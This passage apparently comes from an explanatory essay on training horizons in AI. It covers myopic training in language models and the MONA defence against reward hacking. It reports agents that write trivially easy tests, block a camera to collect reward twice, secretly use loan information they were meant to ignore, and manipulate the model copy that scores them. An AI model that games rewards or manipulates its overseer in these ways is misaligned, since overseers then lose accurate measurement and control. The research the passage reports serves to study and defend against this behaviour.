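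*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measures how much these later terms matter. The paper distinguishes two explanations for why the internal results at one position help with later predictions. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something for later predictions even though it doesn't help with the current one. With *breadcrumbs*, the results that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, the paper removes the later terms from the gradient, which it calls myopic training. Later positions can still use earlier results, but their prediction errors no longer train the earlier computation.

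The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers. At each position, it must usually repeat the current number, but with probability p it must instead apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. Computing the function for each number as it arrives is much easier than computing all ten values at once, but it doesn't help with the current answer. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that the network will never need a given value. A network trained normally learned to prepare the values anyway. Its error, rescaled by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopically trained network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

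The effect was much smaller for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model's error was 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's, so it typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. Reading earlier positions reduced the error by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. About 94% of the benefit therefore remained without any training signal from later errors, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation for a model of this size.

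Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already been pretrained normally, so the comparison measures the effect of further myopic training rather than myopic training from the start. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which limits how far ahead any preparation could reach.

These results concern how a model prepares its predictions, which is different from choosing words for their later effects. During this kind of training, the text is already written, so the model can't reduce its later errors by steering the text towards something more predictable. Reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself removes this restriction.

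### Foresight supplied by an overseer

Some researchers deliberately shorten the training horizon and add foresight by other means. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this as a defence against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers don't want. They focus mainly on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor early to collect undeserved reward later.

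MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training reinforces the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. This is equivalent to training with γ = 0 on a reward that includes a forecast.

Under MONA, the cart could learn to protect its wheels if an inspector who knows about wheel wear deducts 20 as soon as it takes the shortcut. The deduction outweighs the extra parcel, so the cart learns to avoid the shortcut even though no update ever includes a breakdown. An inspector who doesn't know about the wear makes no deduction, so the cart takes the shortcut.

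Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of training, an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

### Tests, cameras and loans

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It was rewarded first for writing valid and correct test cases, then for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test cases with the reward from both steps, so the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

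MONA trained each step only on its own reward. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues ran each ten times, so the difference came from how far back the training carried the second reward. To leave room for improvement, they prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, which they believe may have affected its learning in subtle ways.

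A second experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode should end after one box, but if the agent blocks the camera first, it can collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent perfect approval, calculated from a policy that behaved as intended, and varied how many steps ahead it optimised. An agent that optimised one step at a time behaved as intended, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

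With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to do this and short enough to avoid the hack. In these versions, rewards within the chosen number of steps count in full and later ones don't count at all. Even this cut-off isn't completely tight, because rewards beyond the window for today's action can affect how the agent learns to act tomorrow, and tomorrow's behaviour affects the rewards inside today's window.

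In a third experiment, on loan applications, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning secretly used information it was supposed to ignore, while a model trained with MONA did not.

### The cost of relying on approval

Under MONA, the agent loses strategies whose value the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have given it low approval. They also say MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and prints stored answers. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to justify the loss of performance.

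The protection also depends on how the overseer determines approval. The overseer could predict an action's results, watch a simulation of them, or wait to see what happens. If the overseer waits and then calculates the approval from the actual rewards, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the formula still has γ = 0. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how well a fixed copy of the model completed the task after each action. The agent learned to manipulate the copy, and the hacking returned.

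*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) follows up on this problem by replacing the perfect approval in the grid task with learned approval. It describes pilot runs that vary the kind of approval, the horizon length and the amount of training data.

With the best learned overseer, the agent was not observed hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* interprets this as a failure to learn the task well enough, rather than a return of hacking. A low rate of hacking is less reassuring in an agent that rarely completes the task, because it may also be too poorly trained to hack. The result suggests that learning good approval could be difficult even in a very small environment, though one set of pilot runs can't show how well a larger effort would do.

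### Rewarding a long horizon or permitting one

A policy can also pursue distant consequences that training doesn't reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to do only that, or to collect as many coins as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same reward in training, training permits the long-term goal without rewarding it. Which goal the model learns then depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for the network to represent.

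Suppose training uses shifts of 200 steps and ignores everything after each shift, but a wheel damaged in one shift stays on the cart and breaks in a later one. The cart can reach the loading bay by a smooth aisle or by a rough one that can damage its wheels. If both take equally long, a cart that avoids the rough aisle to protect its wheels earns as much as one that ignores wheel damage, so training permits the longer horizon. If the rough aisle is quicker and allows one more parcel per shift, training pushes the cart to use it. If an inspector deducts 2 points for entering the rough aisle, or a selection process keeps the carts that deliver the most over many shifts, training rewards avoiding it.

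The finished cart might behave the same way under each explanation, so a developer would need to change the training to find out which is right. The developer could retrain the cart with wheels that never break, leaving all rewards within a shift unchanged. If the cart stops avoiding the rough aisle, the later breakdowns had been influencing training, perhaps through selection. If it still avoids the aisle, the developer could also remove the inspector's deductions. If the cart avoids the aisle even then, it is following a preference that training permitted but did not reward. Testing the finished cart's choices could then help show whether that preference concerns the wheels' future or is an arbitrary habit.
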